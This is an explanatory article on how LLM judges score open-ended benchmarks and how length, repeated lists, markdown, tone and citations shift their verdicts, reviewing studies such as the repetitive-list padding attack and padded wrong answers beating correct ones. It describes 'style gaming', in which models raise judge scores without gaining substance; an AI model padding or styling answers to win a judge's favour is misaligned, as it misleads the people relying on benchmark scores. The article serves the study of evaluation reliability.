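# How writing style raises LLM judges' benchmark scores without raising capability

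## How LLM judges score benchmarks

A benchmark for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a set of questions and a method for scoring the answers. When each question has one right answer, a short program can check a model's replies against an answer key. Open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, have no key, so since 2023 developers have often used another language model to score the answers. A model prompted to score or compare other models' answers is called an *LLM judge*, and the benchmark result it produces, whether a grade or a percentage of wins, is a *judge score*. Because the judge reads the answer as written, length, lists, headings and tone can all affect the score. A model can therefore score higher by writing differently, without knowing more or solving more problems.

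### Why a model does the grading

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of using LLMs as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They started from the observation that people strongly preferred chat assistants to their *base models* (models pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as assistants), while standard multiple-choice tests barely distinguished the two. In one comparison, two models had to give three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. The base model LLaMA-13B produced three nearly identical lines about the money supply. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B further trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment.

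Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the overlap between an answer and a reference text, which is of little use when many different answers would be good. Human graders can handle open-ended answers, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues paid theirs $20 for every 20 questions.

### Three forms of judging

In *single-answer grading*, the judge sees one question and one answer. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues instructs the judge to be impartial, to consider the answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to write a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. A program extracts the ratings and averages them over all the questions. Two of the criteria, depth and level of detail, arguably favour longer answers.

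In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The prompt lists the same six criteria and tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, the names of the assistants and the length of the responses. The single-answer prompt does not tell the judge to ignore length. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences that a ten-point scale can miss, and its results should change less from one judge model to another. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 50 models make 1,225 pairs. Most benchmarks avoid this by comparing every model with one fixed baseline model. A model's *win rate* is the share of questions on which the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's.

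Either kind of prompt can also include a reference answer for the judge to grade against. Zheng and colleagues introduced this method because GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, misjudged answers to arithmetic problems it could solve. In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers, $115 and $295, to a question about the total price of ten books. It judged $295 correct and gave a faulty calculation to support it, but when asked the question on its own, it gave the correct total, $280. In a test with 10 mathematics questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told the judge to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the judge solved it in a separate step and then received its own solution as the reference.

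Current models are good at checking answers against a verified correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models 600 hard questions, each with a model's answer and the verified correct answer. On average, the judges classified 96.5% of the answers correctly. This slightly overstates their accuracy, because the study treated the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth for 553 of the 600 items. The judges also differed in the kind of error they made. The share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer, rather than rejecting a correct one, varied by up to 56 percentage points between judge models.

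### Position bias and the swap

Pairwise comparison has its own weakness, *position bias*. The judge tends to prefer the answer shown first (or, less often, second). To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of their benchmark twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases.

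To correct for position bias, evaluators can call the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Any other result is a tie. Alternatively, they can call the judge once per question with the positions assigned at random, so that the bias averages out over many questions.

Position bias mattered most when the answers were close in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 67.5% of cases when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, and in 98.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with the far weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject, at 86% for mathematics and coding, 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. Swapping the answers works against position bias because the experimenter controls the order, but it doesn't address the effects of length and layout, which stay with an answer in either position.

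### The benchmarks of 2023 and 2024

**MT-Bench**, from the same paper by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and roleplay. The second turn builds on the first. For example, one question asks for a blog post about Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 grades both turns out of 10, and a model's score is the average of the 160 grades. GPT-4 itself got 8.99, GPT-3.5 got 7.94 and LLaMA-13B got 2.61.

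**AlpacaEval** uses pairwise comparison. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark as 805 instructions typical of what users typed into a public demo of the Alpaca model. The evaluated model's answer to each instruction is compared with one from the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge also built on GPT-4 Turbo sees the two answers in random order and returns a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. A model identical to the baseline scores 50%.

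Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built **Arena-Hard-Auto**, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, to find harder questions automatically. They sorted 200,000 prompts from real users into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. They then drew 500 prompts from the topics that rated well. The judge writes its own solution first, then rates its preference between the model's answer and an older GPT-4's on a five-point scale. It compares each pair of answers in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. A full run costs about $20, the same as paying one of the human graders above for 20 questions.

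Those 200,000 prompts came from **Chatbot Arena**, where people do the judging. A visitor to the website types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad"; only then do the models' names appear. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported about 240,000 votes by January 2024. They chose pairwise votes over grades because thousands of strangers would never apply the same scale. To turn votes into a ranking they fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and sets the probability that $m$ beats $m'$ at

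$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}.$$

Later votes support the choice. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. People's standards had risen, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

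Developers of judge-graded benchmarks usually try to approximate Chatbot Arena, and some of these benchmarks have similar names, which can cause confusion. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, rejected a published claim of a 112% performance gain on the platform, pointing out that the experiment had used Arena-Hard, which has an LLM judge and no human labels.

**MMLU**, by contrast, is a *ground-truth benchmark*, meaning that its answers are known in advance and scoring them takes no judge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, many of them from practice material for real exams. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and a program checks whether the model assigns the highest probability to the correct letter out of A, B, C and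 D. Guessing yields 25%, untrained online workers scored 34.5%, and the paper's estimate for experts is roughly 89.8%. Because only the letter is scored, writing style cannot raise the result, but MMLU also cannot measure how well a model explains, drafts or follows an instruction over two turns.

### Judge-graded benchmarks in 2026

Most of these tests are now too old to separate leading models, but grading by LLMs has spread. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index. Those graded wholly or partly by an LLM make up at least 45% of the index, according to the weights in the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In HLE-Diamond, the LLM only checks whether an answer equals the known one. AA-Briefcase, which covers multi-week office projects, leaves much more to the judges. Models from three companies share the work of checking deliverables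 against pass-or-fail criteria and comparing them in pairs, once for the quality of the analysis and once for how professional the presentation looks, so style counts towards the score by design. Other parts of the index, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, run test programs instead of using a judge. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, left the index with version 4.0, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

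The main change in method is the replacement of a single overall verdict with a *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classes MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as holistic, and places benchmarks that break quality down into yes-or-no questions at the other end. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is of the second type. Physicians wrote criteria for each of its 5,000 medical conversations, such as a fact the answer must include. GPT-4.1 checks each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). A yes-or-no question about a fact leaves less room for a judge's taste than a grade out of 10. Length can still raise the score, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion, and Artificial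 Analysis reports HealthBench scores with an adjustment for length.

### How well judges agree with people

The case for LLM judges rests on their agreement with human readers. Zheng and colleagues had 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions, and collected about 3,000 votes. They defined agreement between two types of judge as the probability that a randomly chosen judge of each type would vote the same way on a random question. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes and the experts agreed with one another on 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing.

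The 85% describes the clearer cases, because it leaves out ties, and a verdict that flipped when the answers changed places counted as a tie. That left 859 of 1,343 votes. GPT-4's 85% can exceed the 81% agreement between people without GPT-4 judging better than a person, because a judge that sides with the majority agrees with individuals more often than they agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. In the same data, individual experts matched the majority of experts in 90% of non-tied votes, which Zheng and colleagues regard as the ceiling for any judge, and GPT-4 came fairly close to it.

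That result holds for one judge, on answers of a few hundred words at most. Judges do worse on long documents. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer models on outputs that averaged over 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With a plain prompt, GLM-5.1 matched the experts' judgments 61% of the time on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a count in which fewer than 8% of language-generation studies that used an LLM judge checked the judge against human judgments.

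### Style, substance and style gaming

Suppose a user asks why people put salt on icy roads. One answer is: "Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so the ice melts even a few degrees below zero." Another opens with "Great question!", adds the heading "How road salt works", makes the same two points as bullets, and repeats them in a closing sentence. The answers have the same *substance*, which includes the claims and reasoning, whether they are correct, and whether the answer does what the user asked. They differ in *style*, which includes features such as length, lists, headings, and tone that can change while the claims and reasoning stay the same. If a judge gives the plain answer a 7 and the decorated one an 8, the extra point is for style. The difference would be partly one of substance if the second answer had added that salt stops working in severe cold, or if the user had asked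 for a list.

As a rough model, the judge score $J$ of an answer $a$ is a substance part plus a style part:

$$J(a) = Q(a) + T(a).$$

*Style gaming* means raising $J$ through $T$ without changing $Q$, whether deliberately or as a side effect of training. Dubois and colleagues similarly separate the direct effect of an answer's quality on the judge from indirect effects through features such as length. Rewarding style need not be a mistake, since headings can help a reader, but it becomes one when people take $J$ as a measure of what a model can do.

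For pairwise comparison, the same idea fits into the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(Q_a - Q_b) + (T_a - T_b)]}}.$$

If answer $a$ has a style advantage of 0.5, it wins 62% of the time against an answer of equal substance, instead of 50%. If it is also ahead by 4 in substance, the style advantage raises its chance of winning only from 98.2% to 98.9%. This is one reason high average agreement with people can hide a bias. The six models in the MT-Bench study ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and many of the pairs were so unequal that a preference for bullet points could not have changed the verdict. GPT-4 agreed with the experts nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal models and about 70% of the time on closely matched ones, which is the relevant figure for a developer trying to overtake a close rival.

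The agreement rate also doesn't show which model a judge's errors favor. Suppose people compare two equally good models on 100 questions and prefer each model on 50, and a judge agrees with them on 85. If the 15 disagreements are random, they roughly cancel and the win rate stays near 50%. If all 15 favor the model with the longer answers, its win rate rises to 65%, but agreement is still 85%. Adding more questions doesn't fix this, because errors that consistently favor one model don't average out.

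Finally, researchers measure agreement on answers that nobody has yet tuned to please the judge. In such a sample, length may be a fair guide to quality, and a judge that favours longer answers will often agree with people. Dubois and colleagues point out that length can become a poor guide once model builders optimise for the score. AlpacaEval's creators randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length and style, because the human annotators in their data had similar preferences. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models were able to exploit those preferences far more than they probably could with human readers. Zheng and colleagues had already found direct evidence of the weakness in 2023, when they padded answers by repeating their lists in different words and asked the judges which version was better.

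## Padding an answer with a repeated list

Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding any information. They then added the reworded items to the start of the original list. Each judge compared the padded answer with the original, and failed if it preferred the padded one. In this *repetitive-list attack*, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers, and GPT-4 failed on 8.7%.

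### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how to make cut flowers last longer, and a model answers with three numbered tips. The padded version has six.

| Item | Original answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trim the stems at an angle, so they take up more water. | Cut the stem ends diagonally, which helps the flowers drink. |
| 2 | Change the water every two days to keep bacteria down. | Replace the water every other day so that bacteria can't build up. |
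| 3 | Keep the vase out of direct sunlight. | Stand the vase where the sun doesn't reach it. |
| 4 | | Trim the stems at an angle, so they take up more water. |
| 5 | | Change the water every two days to keep bacteria down. |
| 6 | | Keep the vase out of direct sunlight. |

The padded list has 60 words instead of 29 but gives the same three tips. A judge passes if it picks the original or declares a tie. If anything, the original should win, because the padded version wastes the reader's time. In the notation of the previous section, padding leaves $Q$ the same or lowers it slightly, so a win for the padded answer must come from $T$.

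Zheng and colleagues print a cruder example than this one. The question is about the central dogma of molecular biology, and the original answer lists two processes, transcription and translation. The padded answer adds GPT-4's rewordings of both, and their labels, "Transcription rephrased" and "Translation rephrased", make the repetition obvious. GPT-3.5 still called the padded answer more comprehensive, and Claude-v1 called it fuller and more insightful. Claude-v1 also credited it with naming the person who coined the term, though both answers do. GPT-4 identified the redundancy and chose the shorter answer.

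### What the design isolates

Preferring the longer of two ordinary answers may be justified, since longer answers often contain more information. That justification doesn't apply to this attack, which keeps everything in the original answer and adds a list that contains nothing new. The same judges always returned a tie when they compared two identical answers, so they could recognise equal answers and would rate them as equal. The pairwise prompt also included an instruction to ignore length.

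A judge may fail this attack because it prefers longer answers, or because it misses the repetition and counts six items as six separate pieces of advice. The attack can't distinguish between these causes. Both distort the benchmark score equally, but more careful reading would prevent only the second.

The order of the answers is a bigger concern. Zheng and colleagues don't report whether they showed each pair in both orders, and in their printed example the padded answer comes first. Their test with identical answers doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that calls identical answers a tie can still favour the first one when they differ. Claude-v1 had shown a strong position bias, and GPT-3.5 had favoured the first of two similar answers in 50% of cases, so if the padded answer always came first, position alone could account for most of Claude-v1's failures and many of GPT-3.5's.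 If the padded answer had to win in both orders, the result is worse for the judges than it looks, because Claude-v1 rarely gave the same verdict in both.

A judge's praise for an answer's "detail" doesn't prove that the judge preferred it for its length. In the paper's example of position bias, GPT-4 praised whichever answer came first as the more detailed one.

### What 23 answers can show

The percentages correspond to 21 failures out of 23 for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, and 2 out of 23 for GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the counts are enough to compute them. For GPT-4, the upper end of an exact 95% interval is the failure rate $p$ at which two or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time:

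$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{23}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{23-k}=0.025.$$

The solution, $p \approx 0.28$, is the upper end of the interval, and similar reasoning gives a lower end of about 0.01. GPT-4's true failure rate on such answers could therefore be from 1% to 28%. For Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, the range is 72% to 99%.

The intervals are wide but far from overlapping. Because all three judges saw the same 23 answers, GPT-3.5 must have failed on at least 19 that GPT-4 passed, and GPT-4 failed on at most 2 that GPT-3.5 passed. Even if the split were 21 to 2, the least favourable case, two equally vulnerable judges would differ this much less than once in 15,000 tries. So chance doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4 and the other two. But the sample is too small to show that GPT-4 was close to immune, or to rank Claude-v1 against GPT-3.5.

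GPT-4 wrote the padding and was also the judge least swayed by it. It may have been the strongest reader of the three judges, or it may have been unusually good at recognising its own rewording. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no other model wrote padding for comparison.

*Comparing verbosity bias in Human and LLM based evaluators* (Dsouza, 2023) raises a different objection, that the attack may reveal little about real benchmarks because strong models don't normally write every list twice. In ordinary pairs of MT-Bench answers, Dsouza found that human experts preferred the longer answer 61% of the time and GPT-4 66% of the time. The objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how much length distorts a leaderboard. But longer answers in ordinary pairs also tend to have more content, so even the 66% could reflect good judgment. An artificial test is needed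 to show that a judge will reward length that adds no content.

### Padding a wrong answer

In the repetitive-list attack, both answers are equally correct, so a judge that prefers the padded one makes a fairly harmless mistake. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether padding can make a wrong answer win, which is a more serious failure. One test used JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o lengthened only the wrong answer, by about half, with redundant phrasing, examples that restate existing points and elaborations of earlier claims. Seven judges then compared the pairs.

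Li and colleagues don't report how this affected accuracy. Their table marks the results as "n.r." because they don't consider figures for altered pairs equivalent to figures for original ones. The individual verdicts are in the released data.

They do report results for a similar test on their own benchmark, JudgerEva-Standard, which has 2,092 questions in areas such as medicine, law and mathematics. Each question has a correct answer and a wrong one in which GPT-4o inserted a single subtle error. For the padding test, GPT-4o expanded the wrong answer to about twice its length and left the correct one unchanged.

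| Judge | Right without padding | Right both with and without padding | Same verdict with and without padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 85.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 85.3% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 82.0% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 62.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92% | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 51.0% | 58.6% |

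The first column is approximate because it averages the published results for four kinds of planted error. The seven judges look fairly similar without padding but differ widely with it. GPT-4o lost the right verdict on roughly three pairs in ten, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only a few in a hundred. The spread is even greater on the 245 questions that at least one judge got wrong without padding. On these questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right both times on 84.7% of pairs, GPT-4o on 20.4% and GPT-4o-mini on 10.6%, although selecting questions by the judges' own errors lowers these figures.

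Some of these failures may occur because doubling the text around a single subtle error makes the error harder to find, rather than because the judges prefer length. The seven judges rank almost the same on the padding test as on spotting fabricated facts, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Some correlation is expected because both measures require the right verdict, and the sample is small. Still, the result suggests that careful reading protects a judge against padding.

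In an earlier study, padding had a much smaller effect. For *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 500 mathematics and science questions, each with a good answer and a weaker one, and had GPT-4o lengthen one of the two without improving it. Six judges kept their original verdict in 88% to 98% of cases. Verdicts sometimes change even when the same question is repeated without padding, but in that test they matched in 97% to nearly 100% of cases. Compared with this baseline, padding reduced agreement by between about 2 percentage points for GPT-4o and 11 for Qwen2-72B.

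Ye and colleagues suggest that the quality differences between their answers were too obvious for a bias to outweigh, as the Bradley–Terry formula in the previous section would predict. The share of unchanged verdicts is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't show which way the other verdicts changed. In a further test with increasing amounts of padding, some judges favored very long answers less, while others favored them more.

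Writing the padding doesn't reliably help a judge resist it, so having written it may not explain why GPT-4 resisted the repetitive-list attack. GPT-4o wrote the padding in both studies, and it was the most resistant of the six judges in the first but one of the least resistant of the seven in the second.

### Repetition, reasoning and prompts

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested the closest recent variant of the original attack, which repeats sentences word for word. It appended repeated sentences to reference answers and showed each pair in both orders to a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model chose the padded answer in 7.5% of judgments in English (3 of 40), 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi (10 of 40). The 40 judgments per language came from only ten source answers. The padding was also slight, since the formula as printed adds one sentence at both of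 the study's severity settings. The English result shows that even a small judge can usually detect exact repetition, which is easier to spot than a rewording.

Letting the judge reason first also helps. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had a model make the losing answers wordier in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with labelled winners. They tested Qwen 3 4B, a small model that can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first. Its consistency under padding averaged 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. On the hardest chat questions, consistency rose from 59.5% to 71.9%. In both modes, padding lowered its consistency on those questions more than any other manipulation in the study, including swapping the order of the answers and claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them.

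The judge's prompt also matters. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) studies a similar attack with five open models, adding fluent but redundant text to one answer, and compares three ways of prompting the judge. With the baseline prompt, 4% to 11% of outcomes shifted towards the padded answer. With the most robust prompt, 0% to 2% did. The padding affected the written explanations more than the verdicts. With the baseline prompt, 30% to 55% of explanations echoed the padding cue. A judge can therefore reach the same verdict and still describe the padded answer differently.

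All of these tests use pairwise comparison. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found only a small effect in single-answer grading, where the judge has no shorter version to compare with. An LLM added a few explanatory or transitional phrases to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, without changing the meaning. Llama-3.1-8B's grades on a ten-point scale rose by 0.16 points on average, and by 0.04 to 0.32 points depending on the benchmark. Several of the nine increases are too small to distinguish from noise. The additions were also much milder than doubling a list, so the result doesn't show that single-answer grading is safe from heavier padding.

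### Have stronger judges outgrown the weakness?

The best LLM judges now resist padding almost completely, but many widely used ones don't. When Li and colleagues doubled the length of the wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed about 6% of its verdicts and GPT-4o changed a third. Their test was harder than the original repeated-list test, which Claude-v1 failed 21 times out of 23 and the older GPT-4 resisted. A good result on repeated lists therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on subtler padding, though the two tests are too different to show that GPT-4o is a weaker judge than GPT-4.

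Progress has also varied by developer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter of two equivalent answers, while Gemini 2.5 and Llama judges preferred the longer. None of these studies repeats the original 23-answer attack on a current judge. Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and judges released since then may do better.

An existing benchmark's vulnerability to padding, though, depends on the judge it already uses. Switching to a better judge would make new scores hard to compare with old ones, which is a reason to keep the old judge. AlpacaEval's judge is built on GPT-4 Turbo. In tests by Ye and colleagues, padding changed about 7 to 8 more of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts per hundred than repeating the judgment without padding did.

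## Which features of style judges reward

Padding tests vary only the length of an answer, but judges also respond to formatting, tone and grammar. Some of these affect scores far more than others. In one experiment, a model lost almost its entire score when its answers were sarcastic, and about an eighth when every answer contained a wrong fact. Most of the judges tested strongly prefer formatted text to plain prose, but only some prefer longer answers.

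### Five criteria and an overall verdict

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied what a judge's verdict depends on. They kept Arena-Hard-Auto's questions and pairwise comparisons but rewrote the prompt so that the judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The models tested ranged from OPT-125M, a very small older model, to versions of Llama-3-8B and GPT. The table shows how closely each criterion's score followed the overall score across the models, averaged over four judges. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

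| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly give some criteria more weight than others, with style near the top. The correlations alone can't establish this. The models being judged differ widely in ability, and a model that writes better usually gets more facts right as well, so both scores would rise with the verdict even if the judge based it only on facts. The judge also gives all six judgments in one reply, where they can influence one another. Style comes last in the prompt's list of criteria, so a judge that follows the list judges style immediately before giving the verdict.

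A further analysis in the same paper suggests that the judge hardly separates correctness, completeness and style, and seems to mark up an answer it favours on all three. In 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, all three depended about equally on one underlying factor. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between its judgments of style and correctness.

The prompt's definition of style is another reason for caution. Under it, varied vocabulary and a friendly tone count in an answer's favor, while generic introductions, pat summaries and long lists count against it. The top-scoring model in the altered-answer experiment below was Magpie+DPO, a version of Llama-3-8B. Its printed sample answer opens with "What a fantastic idea!", contains six lists and ends with "Good luck!" If the style scores followed the verdicts as closely as the table suggests, this model scored well on style despite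 breaking much of the definition. The 0.999 is therefore better evidence that the style score repeats the judge's overall impression than that any particular feature created it.

### Changing one feature at a time

The second experiment tests causes more directly. Feuer and colleagues changed all of Magpie+DPO's answers in one respect at a time and measured how far its score fell, as a percentage of the original score. GPT-4o-mini made the stylistic changes and also served as the judge. The researchers inserted factual errors themselves.

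| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One wrong fact | 13% |
| Compression | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model that scored 40 would drop to about 35 if its answers contained wrong facts, 15 if they were compressed and below 2 if they were sarcastic.

These figures overstate how much judges favor style over substance, because some of the alterations also changed the content. The compression prompt included instructions for GPT-4o-mini to keep the core meaning but remove "helpful tips and commentary". In the printed example, a plan for a chatbot that answers questions from data files, the compressed version no longer explains what the suggested software libraries do. Part of the 63% is therefore a penalty for missing content. The sarcastic version of the same answer replaces some named libraries with jokes, and its prompt included an instruction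 to annoy the reader. Most people would mark that version down too, and the judge had instructions to expect a friendly tone.

The wrong fact, however, could be a small flaw. In the example, one bullet point out of dozens now recommends formatting data inconsistently, and the rest of the plan is intact. A reader who noticed might reasonably prefer the flawed plan to a much thinner one. The experiment shows that one error per answer has little effect on this judge's verdicts, but a fair comparison of style with accuracy would need errors that ruin the answer.

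A study of six judges by Ye and colleagues also supports the finding on tone. Rewriting an answer to a mathematics or science question in an emotional tone left the verdict unchanged in only 65% to 80% of cases, well below the figures for padding. The judges mostly penalized emotion, as their verdicts tended to become less accurate when the better answer was rewritten this way and became more accurate when the worse one was. Cheerful rewrites did the least damage and fearful ones the most.

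Adding citations can raise or lower an answer's score. Ye and colleagues added fake ones and found that some judges openly favoured the answers containing them. Feuer and colleagues added real references to a model's answers, either as a list at the end or spread through the text, and the model's score fell by almost half. The judge, again GPT-4o-mini, often called the references unnecessary.

### Long flawed answers against short correct ones

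Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023) had already compared errors with length and grammar more systematically. GPT-4 answered each of 40 general questions in 12 versions, which were about 100 or 50 words long and had various factual or language errors. The researchers corrected versions that didn't fit the description. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major ones included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. GPT-4, Claude-1, crowd workers and a group of experts then compared the versions in pairs.

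The results are Elo ratings, which work like Bradley–Terry strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The table shows how many points each change lowered the rating relative to the correct 100-word answer. The human judges declared more ties, which compresses their ratings, so the drops are best compared within a column.

| Change | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Experts | Crowd workers |
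|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 386 | 268 | 133 | 121 |
| One minor factual error | 67 | 55 | 25 | 17 |
| About three minor factual errors | 276 | 138 | 138 | 59 |
| About three major factual errors | 621 | 341 | 270 | 66 |
| Spelling mistakes | 269 | 194 | 24 | 50 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 711 | 416 | 54 | 76 |

When GPT-4 was the judge, cutting a correct answer to half its length lowered the rating more than adding three minor errors to a long one. GPT-4's ratings imply that the long flawed answer would beat the short correct one 65% of the time, whereas the experts rated the two almost equally. GPT-4 also penalised bad grammar more than major factual errors, while the experts' penalty for bad grammar was only a fifth of their penalty for major errors.

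GPT-4 penalized three major errors far more than brevity, so it did consider substance. The length penalty isn't purely about style, because the prompt asked for detail and a 50-word answer usually contains less information than a 100-word one. The expert figures are rough because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

### Errors that judges miss or discount

An error may barely lower a model's score because the judge misses it, or because the judge detects it and prefers the answer anyway. Wu and Aji found cases of the second kind, in which GPT-4 identified an answer's factual errors and still chose it over a short correct one. They then had GPT-4 judge accuracy, helpfulness and language in separate queries. On accuracy alone, halving an answer's length lowered its rating by 42 points instead of 386, and the short correct answer rated well above the long one with three minor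 errors. GPT-4 could evidently judge accuracy better than its overall verdicts suggested.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that judges also miss changes of substance. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed what the claim said, and human annotators decided in which direction. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after the wording edits. At that setting, 94.5% stayed the same, but the judges changed their verdict on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The main finding is this low sensitivity, since the high stability is partly a product of the threshold.

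The judges were better at noticing when a claim was broadened, such as from "this basin" to "all basins", than when it was made to sound more certain, such as from "may improve" to "consistently improves". Confidence is hard to classify as either style or substance, because removing a "may" changes the tone of a claim but can also make a justified claim unjustified.

### Formatting and length in five judges

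Soumik measured formatting separately from length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the simple markup behind headings, bullets and bold text. Each of five judges saw the pairs in both orders. The formatting preference is

$$b = P(\text{judge picks markdown}) - P(\text{judge picks prose}),$$

which is 0 for an indifferent judge and 1 for one that always picks markdown. With ties counted as half a win, the markdown version's win rate is $50\% + b/2$, so a preference of 0.76 means winning 88% of the time with no better content.

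The length preference is defined the same way, but compares longer and shorter answers instead of markdown and prose. It comes from 50 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to expand a short answer without adding facts. The table's last two columns show the length preference after changes to the judging procedure.

| Judge | Markdown preference | Length preference | With step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning, rubric and both orders |
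|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a second annotator also compared 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 97% of the same pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 83% and GPT-4o in 53%. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. Two people are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the Gemini models' preference is so much stronger that even a large error in that rate wouldn't close the gap.

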